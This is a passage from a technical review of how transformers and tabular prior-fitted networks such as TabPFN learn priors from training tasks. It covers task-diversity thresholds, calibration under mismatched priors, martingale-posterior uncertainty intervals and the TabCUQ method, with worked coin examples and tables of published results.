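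A smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, kept the same threshold when trained on eight times as much data. This suggests that the threshold did not arise because the networks had trained too briefly to memorise a long list. The network also outperformed a predictor that replaced each listed task with a small cloud of similar tasks, even when the cloud's width was chosen to suit new tasks as well as possible. It was therefore probably not using a blurred copy of the list.

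The number of tasks required also grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions per task, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. It was about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions.

The experiment provides limited evidence about calibration for two reasons. First, the networks trained on squared error, so they output a single estimate of y rather than a probability distribution. The experiment therefore shows which prior a network absorbs, but not whether its uncertainty is right. Second, the "new" tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the broad prior that the networks moved towards was also the correct one for the test.

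### Generalisation that fades with training

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to networks that output probabilities. One of its three settings is a version of the coin example with more than two outcomes. The network is trained on a fixed list of urns, then sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorising predictor averages over the listed urns. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count, as (r + 1)/(n + 2) does for heads and tails.

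In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks came close to the generalising predictor early in training and later moved towards the memorising one, which researchers call transient generalisation.

The explanation offered by Wurgaft and colleagues applies Bayes' rule to the training process itself. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, and model the log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps as

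η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is. ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task on the list, while the generalising predictor needs only one rule. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity from the compressed size of its code and data, then raised it to a fitted power β. The other fitted constants, α and γ, control how fast evidence from training accumulates.

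Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. The loss term grows with N and can eventually overtake the penalty. A longer list of training tasks delays this crossover because there is more to store and because the two predictors' outputs become more alike. The time to the crossover therefore grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

The model fits well given that it has only three free constants. In every setting, its predictions of where the networks fall between the two predictors had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the measured positions. But the fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, and in three classification conditions the researchers had to manually multiply the generalising predictor's code size by five.

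Wurgaft and colleagues also object to the label "non-Bayesian". The generalising predictor is exactly Bayesian if the prior is the distribution that produced the tasks, and a learner that prefers simple solutions can rationally choose it. The disagreement is mostly about which prior to use when judging whether a predictor is Bayesian. Users mainly need to know that the network's effective prior differs from the frequencies in its training data and can change as training continues.

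A more substantive dispute is whether generalisation lasts. Raventós and colleagues claimed that above their threshold number of tasks, further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues present a refutation from networks trained on 256 and 512 regression tasks. Over 100,000 steps, these networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising predictor faster. Both task counts are far below the thresholds of 2¹¹ to 2¹⁵ found by Raventós and colleagues, whose own small networks also drifted back towards memorising when trained on so few tasks. The result is therefore weaker evidence against their claim about large numbers of tasks than the word "refutation" suggests.

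Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a possible resolution in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorises. Between the two, it generalises for a while and then memorises, and the generalising period grows very quickly as the number of chains nears the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, they hypothesise that the network generalises indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains. No finite training run can confirm that the generalisation lasts indefinitely.

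Memorising has an advantage on familiar tasks. Gibson et al. note that recognising a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one. Larger networks can store more, and Raventós et al. and Wurgaft et al. both found that added capacity can favour memorising.

Models simple enough to solve mathematically show the same order of events. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a model of documents built from topics. It finds that the data needed for the general solution does not depend on the number of topics, while the data needed for the specialised solution grows in proportion to that number. With enough topics, the specialised solution therefore arrives later and replaces the general one. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily however many tasks there are, but the test loss rises when there are few tasks.

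Ordinary validation can miss this change. If a developer validates on new sequences from the training tasks, the loss keeps improving as the network memorises those tasks, and its forecasts on the new sequences can be well calibrated. The developer would have to test on held-out tasks to see the growing overconfidence.

### Many tasks from a narrow range

A large set of training tasks can still cover a narrow range. If a million training coins have biases spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9, the exact posterior after a long run of flips from a fair coin settles on 0.7, the nearest bias in the training set.

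*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trains transformers on linear functions from only part of the task space, to separate the number of tasks from the range they cover. As the training tasks covered more of the space, the networks switched from a solution that works only within the training range to one that also works outside it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a measured threshold for simulated regression tasks of roughly 120° of "task-angle diversity", the spread of directions among the training tasks, rising to about 135° when noise is added to the labels. The training range must therefore already be wide before networks can generalize beyond it. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) also measures diversity by the separate directions that the training tasks cover, and uses this to explain why in-context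 learning appears to work outside its training distribution.

Proofs of good performance on shifted tasks need some overlap with the training tasks. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves that a pretrained transformer achieves the best possible rate of improvement on any test distribution within a bounded chi-squared divergence of its training prior. That divergence is infinite if the test distribution includes tasks with zero probability under the prior, so the theorem would not cover testing on the fair coin after training on biases of 0.2 and 0.8.

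In their analysis of PFNs, Hülskamp and colleagues use a separate error term for tasks that the prior cannot produce. The term is negative when the network predicts such a task better than the closest task within its prior would allow. Training does not control this term, so a network might generalise well to these tasks or fail.

### What the regression result leaves open about language

Raventós and colleagues suggest that a moderate diversity of tasks may also let language models solve problems unlike anything in their training text. They add that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. Without a count of tasks, we can't tell whether a language model is above or below a threshold.

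The regression experiments also used small networks, with at most 12 layers, and each training sequence consisted of input-output pairs from a single task. Text mixes tasks, includes some far more often than others, and rarely presents examples in pairs. A language model could generalise on common kinds of problem and rely on a few memorised patterns for rare ones. The experiments do not test this, because their tasks were equally frequent.

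The regression result also does not show which broad prior a language model would move towards. In the experiment, a single normal distribution produced every task, and the networks matched the predictions it implies. No known distribution produces the tasks in human writing, so there is no equivalent of ridge regression to check a language model's answers against. Even a model that had moved well beyond its training tasks could have a prior that is wrong for the questions its users ask.

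## TabPFN on real data

TabPFN is a PFN for tables. A user gives it rows with known labels, such as past patients and their diagnoses, and it predicts the labels of new rows. The regression networks that were trained on a fixed list of tasks learned their prior from that list, whereas TabPFN's developers wrote its prior as a simulator. Its calibration on real data therefore depends partly on how closely real tables resemble simulated ones.

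### The simulated prior

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator behind the original TabPFN as a mixture that includes causal generators and Bayesian neural networks. Hülskamp and colleagues used both kinds of generator in their tests. Later versions add missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers, because real tables contain them.

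The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The current version came out in September 2026. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the network has 220 million parameters and handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists no newer base model.

Prior Labs adjusted the simulator for TabPFN-3.5 to produce more realistic wide tables, categorical columns with many distinct values, and grouped data. In grouped data, the new rows come from a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from the labelled rows. Earlier PFNs trailed well-tuned conventional models on these kinds of tables. Changing the simulator changes the prior, so two versions of TabPFN can give different probabilities for the same table even if each matches its own posterior predictive distribution perfectly.

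Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* describes a model trained only on simulated data. For Real-TabPFN-2.5, a variant of an earlier release, Prior Labs continued the training on real datasets. This variant's prior is harder to state because no simulator produced those datasets.

By default, TabPFN-3.5 averages eight predictions, each from a differently permuted copy of the table. All eight use the same weights, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, so the average still depends on a single training run.

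### Coins from another mint

A predictor can apply Bayes' rule exactly and still be miscalibrated if its prior is wrong. Suppose it uses the uniform prior of the original mint, but its coins come from a second mint that makes nearly fair ones. Their biases follow a Beta(10, 10) distribution, with density proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)⁹, and about two thirds of them lie between 0.39 and 0.61.

Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior predictive probability of heads after r heads in n flips is (r + a)/(n + a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which gives the earlier formula (r + 1)/(n + 2). For the second mint's coins, the correct formula is (r + 10)/(n + 20).

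| Flips seen | Forecast from the uniform prior | Share that land heads next | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 13/23 ≈ 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 61/102 ≈ 0.598 | 70/120 ≈ 0.583 | 0.0004 |

After three flips, the expected calibration error over all the second mint's coins is 0.12, almost as large as the 0.13 of the plug-in prediction at the original mint. After 100 flips, it is about 0.014. More flips correct this prior because it gives some weight to every bias, but no number of flips could correct the prior that allowed only biases of 0.2 and 0.8.

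The predictor is overconfident here because its prior assumes more extreme coins than the mint makes. A predictor that assumed Beta(10, 10) at the original mint would instead be underconfident. After three heads, it would give heads a probability of 0.57, while 80% of those coins would land heads on the next flip. Knowing that a prior is wrong therefore does not tell a user whether the predictor will be overconfident or underconfident.

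### Dividing the error in use

Hülskamp and colleagues separate the effects of a wrong prior from two other sources of error. Let Π be the simulated prior and Π′ the distribution of tasks in use. A share λ of the tasks in use are of kinds that the simulator can generate. Their starting point is the network's average log loss in use, R, minus the loss H of an oracle who knows the true rule behind every task. This excess splits as follows:

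R − H = P + λ (A + C + Γ) + (1 − λ) O

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C | Context | Excess loss of the exact posterior predictive distribution on simulated tasks, because a limited number of rows leaves the task uncertain |
| A | Amortization | The network's average divergence from that distribution on simulated tasks |
| P | Coverage | Average divergence between the tasks in use and the closest tasks that the simulator can generate |
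| Γ | Transport | Change in excess loss because some simulated tasks are more common in use than in training |
| O | Off-support | The network's loss on tasks that the simulator cannot generate, relative to the closest task that it can |

Coverage, transport and off-support errors make up the prior error. Training reduces only the amortization error. Users can usually reduce the context error by supplying more labelled rows, but a developer has to change the simulator to reduce the coverage error.

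The transport term is a covariance over simulated tasks between the network's excess loss on a task and how many times more common that task is in use than in training. It is positive if excess loss tends to be higher on tasks that are over-represented in use, and negative if it tends to be lower on them.

The coin example shows that a negative transport term doesn't guarantee calibration. A uniform prior can generate every coin from the second mint, so λ is 1 and the coverage error is zero. Suppose the predictor also computes its posterior exactly, so the amortization error is zero. After three flips, its excess loss averages 0.087 on the original mint's coins, which is the context error. On the second mint's coins it averages 0.071, so the transport term is −0.016. The average is lower because the predictor's excess loss is highest on coins that nearly always land the same way, which the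 second mint rarely makes. Its forecasts for the second mint's coins are still badly calibrated, and a predictor with the correct prior would have an excess loss of only 0.021 on them.

The prior that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 leads to coverage error. If every coin in use has a bias of 0.4, λ is zero. The closest coin the prior can generate has a bias of 0.2, and the divergence between these two coins is the 0.10 per flip that remained no matter how long the run was.

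Tables with more rows than any in training also count as tasks that the simulator cannot generate. Unusual inputs alone do not add to the coverage error, which compares only the rules linking inputs to labels. A network may still predict poorly on such inputs, but that loss belongs to other error terms.

Nobody has measured the prior terms for a working PFN on real tables, and Hülskamp and colleagues list this as an open problem. They report that attempts to score simulators by comparing their output with real datasets have had limited success.

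### Intervals from TabPFN and Gaussian processes

Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, which Müller and colleagues used as priors over curves in their tests. The problems included six mathematical functions with 4 to 40 inputs, each with 10 or 40 training rows per input. Johnson and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% or 5% of the outcome's standard deviation. They repeated each setting with 20 random training sets, tested on 5,000 points, and reported medians.

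They ran the Gaussian processes with the default settings of their own software package, GP+. The defaults include a smooth Gaussian kernel, the function that sets how strongly nearby points resemble each other. Adjusting TabPFN's default settings did not meaningfully improve its results.

Both methods gave a 95% interval for each test outcome, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. The interval score adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses:

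score = (U − L) + 40 × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or 0 if it lies inside)

The factor of 40 is 2/0.05. Lower scores are better. The researchers averaged the score over the test points and divided the average by the standard deviation of the outcomes.

A good score requires accuracy as well as calibration, so it cannot show by itself whether a method is overconfident. The ratio of the average miss penalty to the average interval width gives a rough indication. If errors are normally distributed and the intervals are exactly right, this ratio is 0.19. It rises to 3.5 if the intervals are half as wide as they should be, and falls almost to zero if they are twice as wide. The table gives the ratio for published results, using the low-noise setting for the mathematical functions. Elevators and Pumadyn are standard regression benchmarks that the study treats as real-world data.

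| Problem, training rows | GP width + misses | GP ratio | TabPFN width + misses | TabPFN ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank, 100 | 0.111 + 0.000 | 0 | 2.270 + 0.190 | 0.08 |
| Buckling, 40 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 35 | 0.655 + 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Buckling, 160 | 0.025 + 0.031 | 1.2 | 0.153 + 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Rosenbrock, 400 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 0.33 | 0.467 + 0.033 | 0.07 |
| Elevators, 720 | 1.245 + 0.413 | 0.33 | 1.029 + 0.297 | 0.29 |
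| Pumadyn, 1,280 | 0.865 + 0.085 | 0.10 | 0.907 + 0.231 | 0.25 |

On the Griewank function, TabPFN failed mostly because its predictions were inaccurate. Its typical error was 0.51 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.011 for the Gaussian process, whose kernel suits the function. TabPFN's intervals were about 20 times as wide as the Gaussian process's, and their low miss penalty gives no sign of overconfidence, so they would not have misled a user about how accurate its predictions were.

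The Gaussian process was severely overconfident on Buckling with 40 rows. Almost all of its score came from misses, even though its point predictions were better than TabPFN's. The overconfidence may arise because a Gaussian process averages over curves but usually uses a single maximum-likelihood estimate of its kernel settings, and 40 rows may be too few to determine those settings. Johnson and colleagues do not test this explanation.

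They call TabPFN's intervals on this problem "substantially better-calibrated". But the penalty of 0.001 is much smaller than expected if 5% of outcomes had fallen outside, so the intervals probably contained well over 95% of outcomes. They were safer than the Gaussian process's intervals but probably too wide. With 160 rows, the Gaussian process had the better score, 0.056 against 0.155, because its intervals were so much narrower that the gain outweighed the penalty for misses. Its ratio of 1.2 still suggests overconfidence.

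The result on Rosenbrock was the opposite of the one on Griewank. TabPFN's typical error was 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for the Gaussian process, whose ratio suggests mild overconfidence. Switching to a more flexible kernel improved the Gaussian process's results considerably. Its default kernel was a mismatched prior, but a user can replace a kernel more easily than TabPFN's simulator.

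On the mathematical functions, TabPFN's ratio was nearly always 0.2 or less, so it mostly erred by being too cautious. The main exception was the Ackley function with 10 inputs and 400 rows, at about 0.26. Part of this caution may come from amortization error, since Hülskamp and colleagues found overly wide predictions on low-noise data even when the tasks came from the training prior.

TabPFN's intervals do not show that caution on Elevators and Pumadyn, where its ratios range from 0.25 to 0.29 across three training sizes. These ratios could reflect slight overconfidence or occasional large errors that the intervals correctly allow for. For example, exact 95% intervals for a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, give a ratio of 0.44.

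The study's tables report only widths and penalties. They omit coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, which would help show whether the intervals are calibrated. Release notes from Prior Labs (2026) mention an option to calibrate regression predictions, which would be unnecessary if the raw distributions were always reliable.

Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, reports that the newer TabPFN-3.5 ranks first among 52 methods on ScoringBench, which applies proper scoring rules to the full predicted distribution for numerical outcomes. Like the interval score, this ranking does not separate calibration from accuracy.

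### Calibration as a classifier

There is more direct evidence for classification. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 on images, text and sound, which its simulator was not designed to imitate. They used a pretrained network, called an encoder, to turn each item into a list of numbers, which in most settings they then compressed to between 8 and 96 numbers. TabPFN received the labelled items as a table, with these numbers as columns, and predicted labels for new items.

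One study compared TabPFN with eight standard classifiers in 22,820 trials, using 14 datasets and 11 encoders. Expected calibration error was computed by grouping predictions by the probability of the most likely label. TabPFN had the best average rank across all trials on both log loss and calibration error, while logistic regression was slightly ahead on accuracy.

The next table covers trials with ten classes, 100 labelled examples per class and 96 columns. TabICL v2 is the open PFN that Hülskamp and colleagues studied, and TabDPT is a similar network trained on real tables.

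| Classifier | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 90.5% | 0.031 | 0.287 |
| TabPFN v3 | 90.1% | 0.021 | 0.286 |
| TabICL v2 | 91.3% | 0.019 | 0.254 |
| TabDPT | 91.4% | 0.019 | 0.253 |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 0.069 | 0.581 |
| Linear support vector machine | 88.5% | 0.088 | 0.399 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 84.8% | 0.037 | 1.727 |

Logistic regression is the clearest comparison with maximum likelihood, because it fits one set of weights to the labelled examples by minimising log loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. Its calibration error was more than twice that of TabPFN v2.5. TabDPT, which was trained on real tables, matched the best network trained on simulated ones, so a simulator is not essential. As with the coins, training across many tasks seems to be what matters, whether the tasks are simulated or real.

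Zhang and colleagues emphasise that TabPFN's calibration error was 2.1 to 5.3 times lower than the average of the eight standard classifiers. Its advantage over the best of them was much smaller. The k-nearest-neighbours method had a calibration error of 0.037, although its log loss was six times TabPFN's. It predicts from the labels of the five most similar examples, so any class missing from those five gets a probability of zero. The few resulting mistakes barely affect the average calibration error, but they greatly increase log loss.

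Temperature scaling also removed TabPFN's lead in calibration error. This simple correction raises all of a classifier's probabilities to a common power, chosen using labelled examples, and rescales them to sum to 1. It brought the standard classifiers' errors down to about the level of unadjusted TabPFN, although TabPFN kept its advantage in log loss and accuracy. Temperature scaling improved TabPFN's calibration as well, so its original probabilities had not been fully calibrated on these data.

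TabPFN had a lower average calibration error than every standard classifier when there were at least 20 labelled examples per class, and at every compressed size up to 96 columns. Its calibration was worse when it used all the encoder's columns. With five examples per class, its average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression.

The researchers also adapted encoders to particular tasks in the usual way, by training them together with an output layer to minimise log loss. The average calibration error of these classifiers ranged from 0.13 to 0.23, depending on the number of examples. Replacing the output layer with TabPFN reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.07. This experiment used only one encoder and one dataset for each of images, text and sound.

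The trained networks could also be underconfident. With 50 examples per class on a dataset of spoken digits, fully training the encoder gave 98.7% accuracy but a calibration error of 0.79. These figures imply an average confidence of about 0.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, which ended training once accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving, before confidence had risen to match it.

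The study also reports the coverage of label sets built to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. The standard procedure adds labels in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold chosen on held-out examples. TabPFN's sets contained the correct label 99.7% of the time but included about 5.5 of the ten classes on average. A randomised version of the procedure, which sometimes leaves out the last label, gave 91.4% coverage with an average of 1.39 labels per set. The excess coverage and large sets therefore came mostly from the standard procedure rather than from TabPFN's probabilities.

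### Data that change over time

Zhang and colleagues tested new items from the same datasets as the labelled items. In practice, a bank may use last year's loans to predict this year's defaults, even though the economy has changed since. Suppose a coin from the second mint lands heads 60 times in 100 flips, and then someone bends it so that it lands heads 30% of the time. The exact posterior predictive probability of heads is still 0.583, and more flips from before the bend would not help.

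Hülskamp and colleagues' decomposition does not cover this kind of change, because it assumes the labelled rows and the new row come from the same task. A simulator could include such changes, as the TabPFN-3.5 simulator does for new groups, but the network would then be calibrated only for the kinds and sizes of change the simulator produces.

Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes predictions for later periods and unseen groups. Tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks did best on both kinds of task. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on datasets with up to 100,000 rows. These rankings measure predictive performance, so a model could rank highly and still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

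Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Helli and colleagues, which found that when the data changed over time, TabPFN kept a lower expected calibration error than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The comparison is encouraging, but TabPFN's error could still be too large for a user who needs accurate probabilities.

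## Telling lack of knowledge from chance

A forecaster who has flipped a coin thousands of times and found it fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. So does a forecaster who has never seen the coin and has no reason to favour either side. Both can be perfectly calibrated, yet only the second would learn much from another flip. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would reduce and "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from the flip itself.

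The difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a predictor's uncertainty to choose the next experiment. Existing versions built on TabPFN use its total uncertainty, so they waste experiments where outcomes are merely noisy.

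### Two flips instead of one

The two forecasters make different predictions about two flips of the same coin. Under a uniform prior, the probability of two heads is the average of θ², which is 1/3. Under a Beta(100, 100) prior, which puts nearly all its probability on biases between 0.43 and 0.57, the average is (100 × 101)/(200 × 201), or about 0.251.

| Prior | Heads on first flip | Heads on second, after heads | Two heads | Variance of the bias |
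|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.251 | 0.001 |
| Certain the coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A network that outputs one probability at a time can supply all these numbers. The user asks for the probability of heads, adds an imaginary head to the input, and asks again. The product of the two answers is the probability of two heads, and the variance of the bias follows:

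Var(θ) = P(two heads) − P(heads)² = P(heads) × [P(heads after heads) − P(heads)]

This variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. A single flip with a forecast of 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25. Not knowing the coin's bias accounts for a third of that under the uniform prior, but only half a percent under the Beta(100, 100) prior. After three heads and a uniform prior, the forecast is 0.8 and one more head would raise it to 5/6, so the standard deviation of the bias is about 0.16.

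Predictions for two flips reveal only the variance of a forecaster's belief about the bias. Suppose a third forecaster believes the bias is either 0.21 or 0.79, with equal probability. Her probabilities for one, two and three heads in a row are almost exactly those given by the uniform prior. The first noticeable difference is at four heads, where her probability is 0.196 and the uniform prior gives 0.200. Recovering the whole distribution of a forecaster's belief takes long sequences.

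### Simulating the missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, build a general method on this idea. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations: if we could see every flip the coin will ever make, we would know its bias. A predictor can fill in the missing flips:

1. Give the predictor the observed data and get its distribution for the next observation.
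2. Draw a value at random from that distribution and append it to the data.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the sequence is long.
4. Compute the quantity of interest from the completed sequence, such as the share of heads.
5. Go back to the original data and run the whole procedure again, many times. The spread of the results is the epistemic uncertainty.

With a uniform prior and three heads in three flips, the first imagined flip lands heads with probability 0.8. The next forecast is 5/6 if it lands heads and 4/6 if it lands tails. Early flips change the forecast more than later ones, and the share of heads in each run of imagined flips settles at a value that differs from run to run. About 41% of runs settle below 0.8, which matches the posterior probability that the coin's bias is below 0.8. If the predictor instead assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair, every run settles at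 0.5.

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that this procedure samples from the ordinary posterior whenever the predictions come from Bayes' rule. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten measurements with a noise variance of 1. The predictive distribution for the next measurement has a standard deviation of 1.04, and the posterior for the underlying mean has a standard deviation of 0.30. Extending each run by 1,000 imagined measurements closely reproduced the posterior.

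### The martingale condition

Imagined data contain no information about the world, so on average they should not change the forecast. This is the martingale condition:

E[ p(y | data and imagined observations) | data ] = p(y | data)

The coin satisfies this condition: 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8. Suppose a flawed predictor also gives heads a probability of 0.8, but would move to 0.85 after heads and 0.70 after tails. Its average next forecast is 0.82, so its confidence in heads rises on average without any new information. If such shifts continue, the runs drift away from the original forecast, and their spread reflects both uncertainty and drift. When the condition holds, the forecasts converge and the runs stay centred on the original forecast.

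Fortini and colleagues report that trained transformers, including TabPFN, often break the condition. The results can still be good when this happens. *TabMGP* (2025) samples forward with TabPFN, reports reliable uncertainty on a large collection of simulated and real problems, and concludes that the theory needs weaker, more realistic conditions. Applying the same test to language models is part of asking whether they update as a Bayesian would.

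In *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, Frazier and Wang (2026) add a small bias to a normal predictor at each imagined step, which breaks the martingale condition. The runs still converge if the bias shrinks quickly enough. But when it shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps, they converge to a distribution that captures neither the mean nor the variance of the observed data.

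### Intervals for TabPFN and TabICL

TabPFN's predictive distribution describes the next outcome, including its noise, but a user may want to know how far to trust an estimate of the median outcome for patients with certain features. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) aim to provide intervals for such estimates. Running the full procedure with the network would violate the martingale condition. It would also be slow, because each imagined row requires another pass over a growing table.

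The method therefore uses the network only once, to get the starting distribution at the query point. After each imagined label, a simple formula mixes the current distribution with a narrow bump around that label. This update satisfies the martingale condition by construction. The weight on the bump shrinks as the number of labelled rows grows, more slowly when there are more features. Every imagined row has the query's features, so the method doesn't need to simulate new ones. By default, it makes 50 runs of 50 imagined labels each and corrects for stopping early. Without that correction, intervals for a table of 200 rows and ten features would be almost 40% too narrow even with 1,000 imagined labels.

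In simulations, the outcome was a sum of smooth effects of up to 20 features, plus noise. Training sets had 50 to 800 rows, and each setting had 20 datasets with 100 test points. The intervals were meant to contain the true quantile 90% of the time. Coverage was generally near 90%, but it fell to about 80% in some settings with 50 rows and was too high for medians when half the features were irrelevant.

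The true quantiles are unknown for the eight real datasets, so Nagler and Rügamer trained the network on 20% of the rows and checked whether its intervals contained the prediction of a second network given the other 80%. They compared the method with the bootstrap, which resamples the labelled rows with replacement and reruns the network each time.

| Quantity and network | Coverage, martingale posterior | Coverage, bootstrap |
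|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile, TabPFN | 0.79–0.99 | 0.57–0.90 |
| 90% quantile, TabICL | 0.72–0.91 | 0.40–0.81 |
| Median, TabPFN | 0.70–1.00 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Median, TabICL | 0.84–1.00 | 0.48–0.82 |

The martingale posterior does much better, though the check cannot detect errors that both networks share. Because the simulation leaves out the network, the interval depends only on the starting distribution, the number of rows and the number of features. Two query points with the same starting distribution get the same interval, even if one lies among hundreds of labelled rows and the other is far from all of them. The method's estimates of epistemic uncertainty are a sensible size overall, but they cannot distinguish the well-tested coin from the unfamiliar one unless the network already gives the two coins different starting distributions.

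Fortini and colleagues keep the network in the calculation and avoid imagined data entirely. They feed it the observed rows one at a time and record how much its forecast moves. If gₖ is the forecast after k rows, their simplest formula is

Var(θ) ≈ (1/n²) Σₖ k² (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)²

A forecaster who is certain the coin is fair never changes its prediction, so the variance is zero. The formula is an approximation for long sequences. After three heads under the uniform prior, it gives a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of the correct 0.16. On 200 flips, a transformer trained on uniform coins gave a distribution close to the exact posterior. For TabPFN, coverage approached the stated level as the number of rows grew. The researchers checked their theoretical conditions only on the coin transformer, so those coverage results are the evidence for TabPFN. Nagler and Rügamer object that the method covers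 only probabilities of events, not means or quantiles, and needs many more calls to the network.

### Why the predictor's variance matters

Martingale posteriors inherit the faults of the predictor that generates the imagined data. Frazier and Wang prove that, under general conditions, the runs concentrate on a value that the predictor determines. The resulting intervals are calibrated only if the predictor captures the true process well enough, including the features that control how much the estimate fluctuates.

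Their simplest case is an interval for a mean. The average of n real observations varies around the true mean with variance Var(real)/n. The imagined observations come from the predictor, so the procedure reports a variance of Var(predictor)/n instead. For a stated level of 95%, the actual coverage in large samples is

2Φ(1.96 × √[Var(predictor) / Var(real)]) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A predictor with half the real variance gives intervals about 71% as wide as they should be, which contain the true mean about 83% of the time. One with twice the real variance gives intervals that contain it more than 99% of the time.

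In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, coverage was between 92% and 96% with the right variance and 100% with a doubled one. With a halved variance it was 70% to 75%, below what the formula predicts. This is likely because the simulated predictor kept re-estimating its variance from data it had generated itself, which compounded its overconfidence.

Nagler and Rügamer saw the same dependence in TabPFN, TabICL's counterpart. Coverage fell when they narrowed the starting distribution by a fifth and rose when they widened it by a quarter. PFNs make overly wide predictions on low-noise data, so the intervals built from those predictions should also be too wide.

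How well a predictor's intervals are calibrated can depend on the quantity being estimated. Frazier and Wang applied a normal predictor to skewed data from a gamma distribution. Coverage of its intervals for the mean stayed close to 95%, because the predictor had the right mean and variance. For the median, coverage fell from 48% with 100 observations to 0.5% with 500, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

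One suggested check is to simulate datasets from the predictor and compare them with the real one. Comparing skewness detected the normal predictor's misfit in at least 99% of the gamma datasets, but comparing variance never did. The comparison has to use features that matter to the question, such as the tails for an extreme quantile.

### TabCUQ

In *TabCUQ*, Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) seek intervals for an average outcome or average treatment effect that contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples of labelled rows. This is a frequentist guarantee for one fixed truth, whereas a Bayesian posterior is calibrated on average over its prior.

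A single estimate doesn't show how much estimates can vary. In one example, they drew 20 samples of 100 protein mutations and used TabPFN 2.6 to estimate from each sample how one particular mutation affects stability. Six estimates were positive and 14 were negative. In another example, they estimated the effect of a job-training programme on earnings from before the programme began. The true effect is zero, but the estimates ranged from about −$676 to $952.

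Shi and colleagues distinguish this variation between samples from limited-context bias, an error that remains after averaging over many samples. At one point on a sine curve, TabPFN's estimates from 100 samples of 300 rows averaged 0.57, while the true value was 0.74. Exact Bayesian forecasts also have this kind of bias when the true value is fixed. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the forecast probability of heads, starting from a uniform prior, averages 0.74 after three flips.

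TabCUQ estimates both errors by disturbing the labels:

1. Predict each row's outcome from the other rows, in five batches, and record the errors, shifted so that they average zero.
2. Give each error a random sign and add it back to the prediction, leaving the features unchanged.
3. Feed the altered table to the network and record its new estimate at the query point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times. Let s be the standard deviation of the new estimates, and r the largest distance between any of them and the original estimate.
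5. Report the original estimate plus or minus 1.96s + r.

The noise in this procedure comes from the network's actual errors, so the width does not depend directly on the network's predicted spread. The main change is the term r, the "bias cushion". The next table shows coverage with and without it. The simulated cases use query points far from the centre of the data, where bias is largest.

| Test of TabPFN 2.6, stated level 95% | Without cushion | With cushion |
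|---|---|---|
| Eight simulations with one feature | 0.677–0.945 | 0.970–1.000 |
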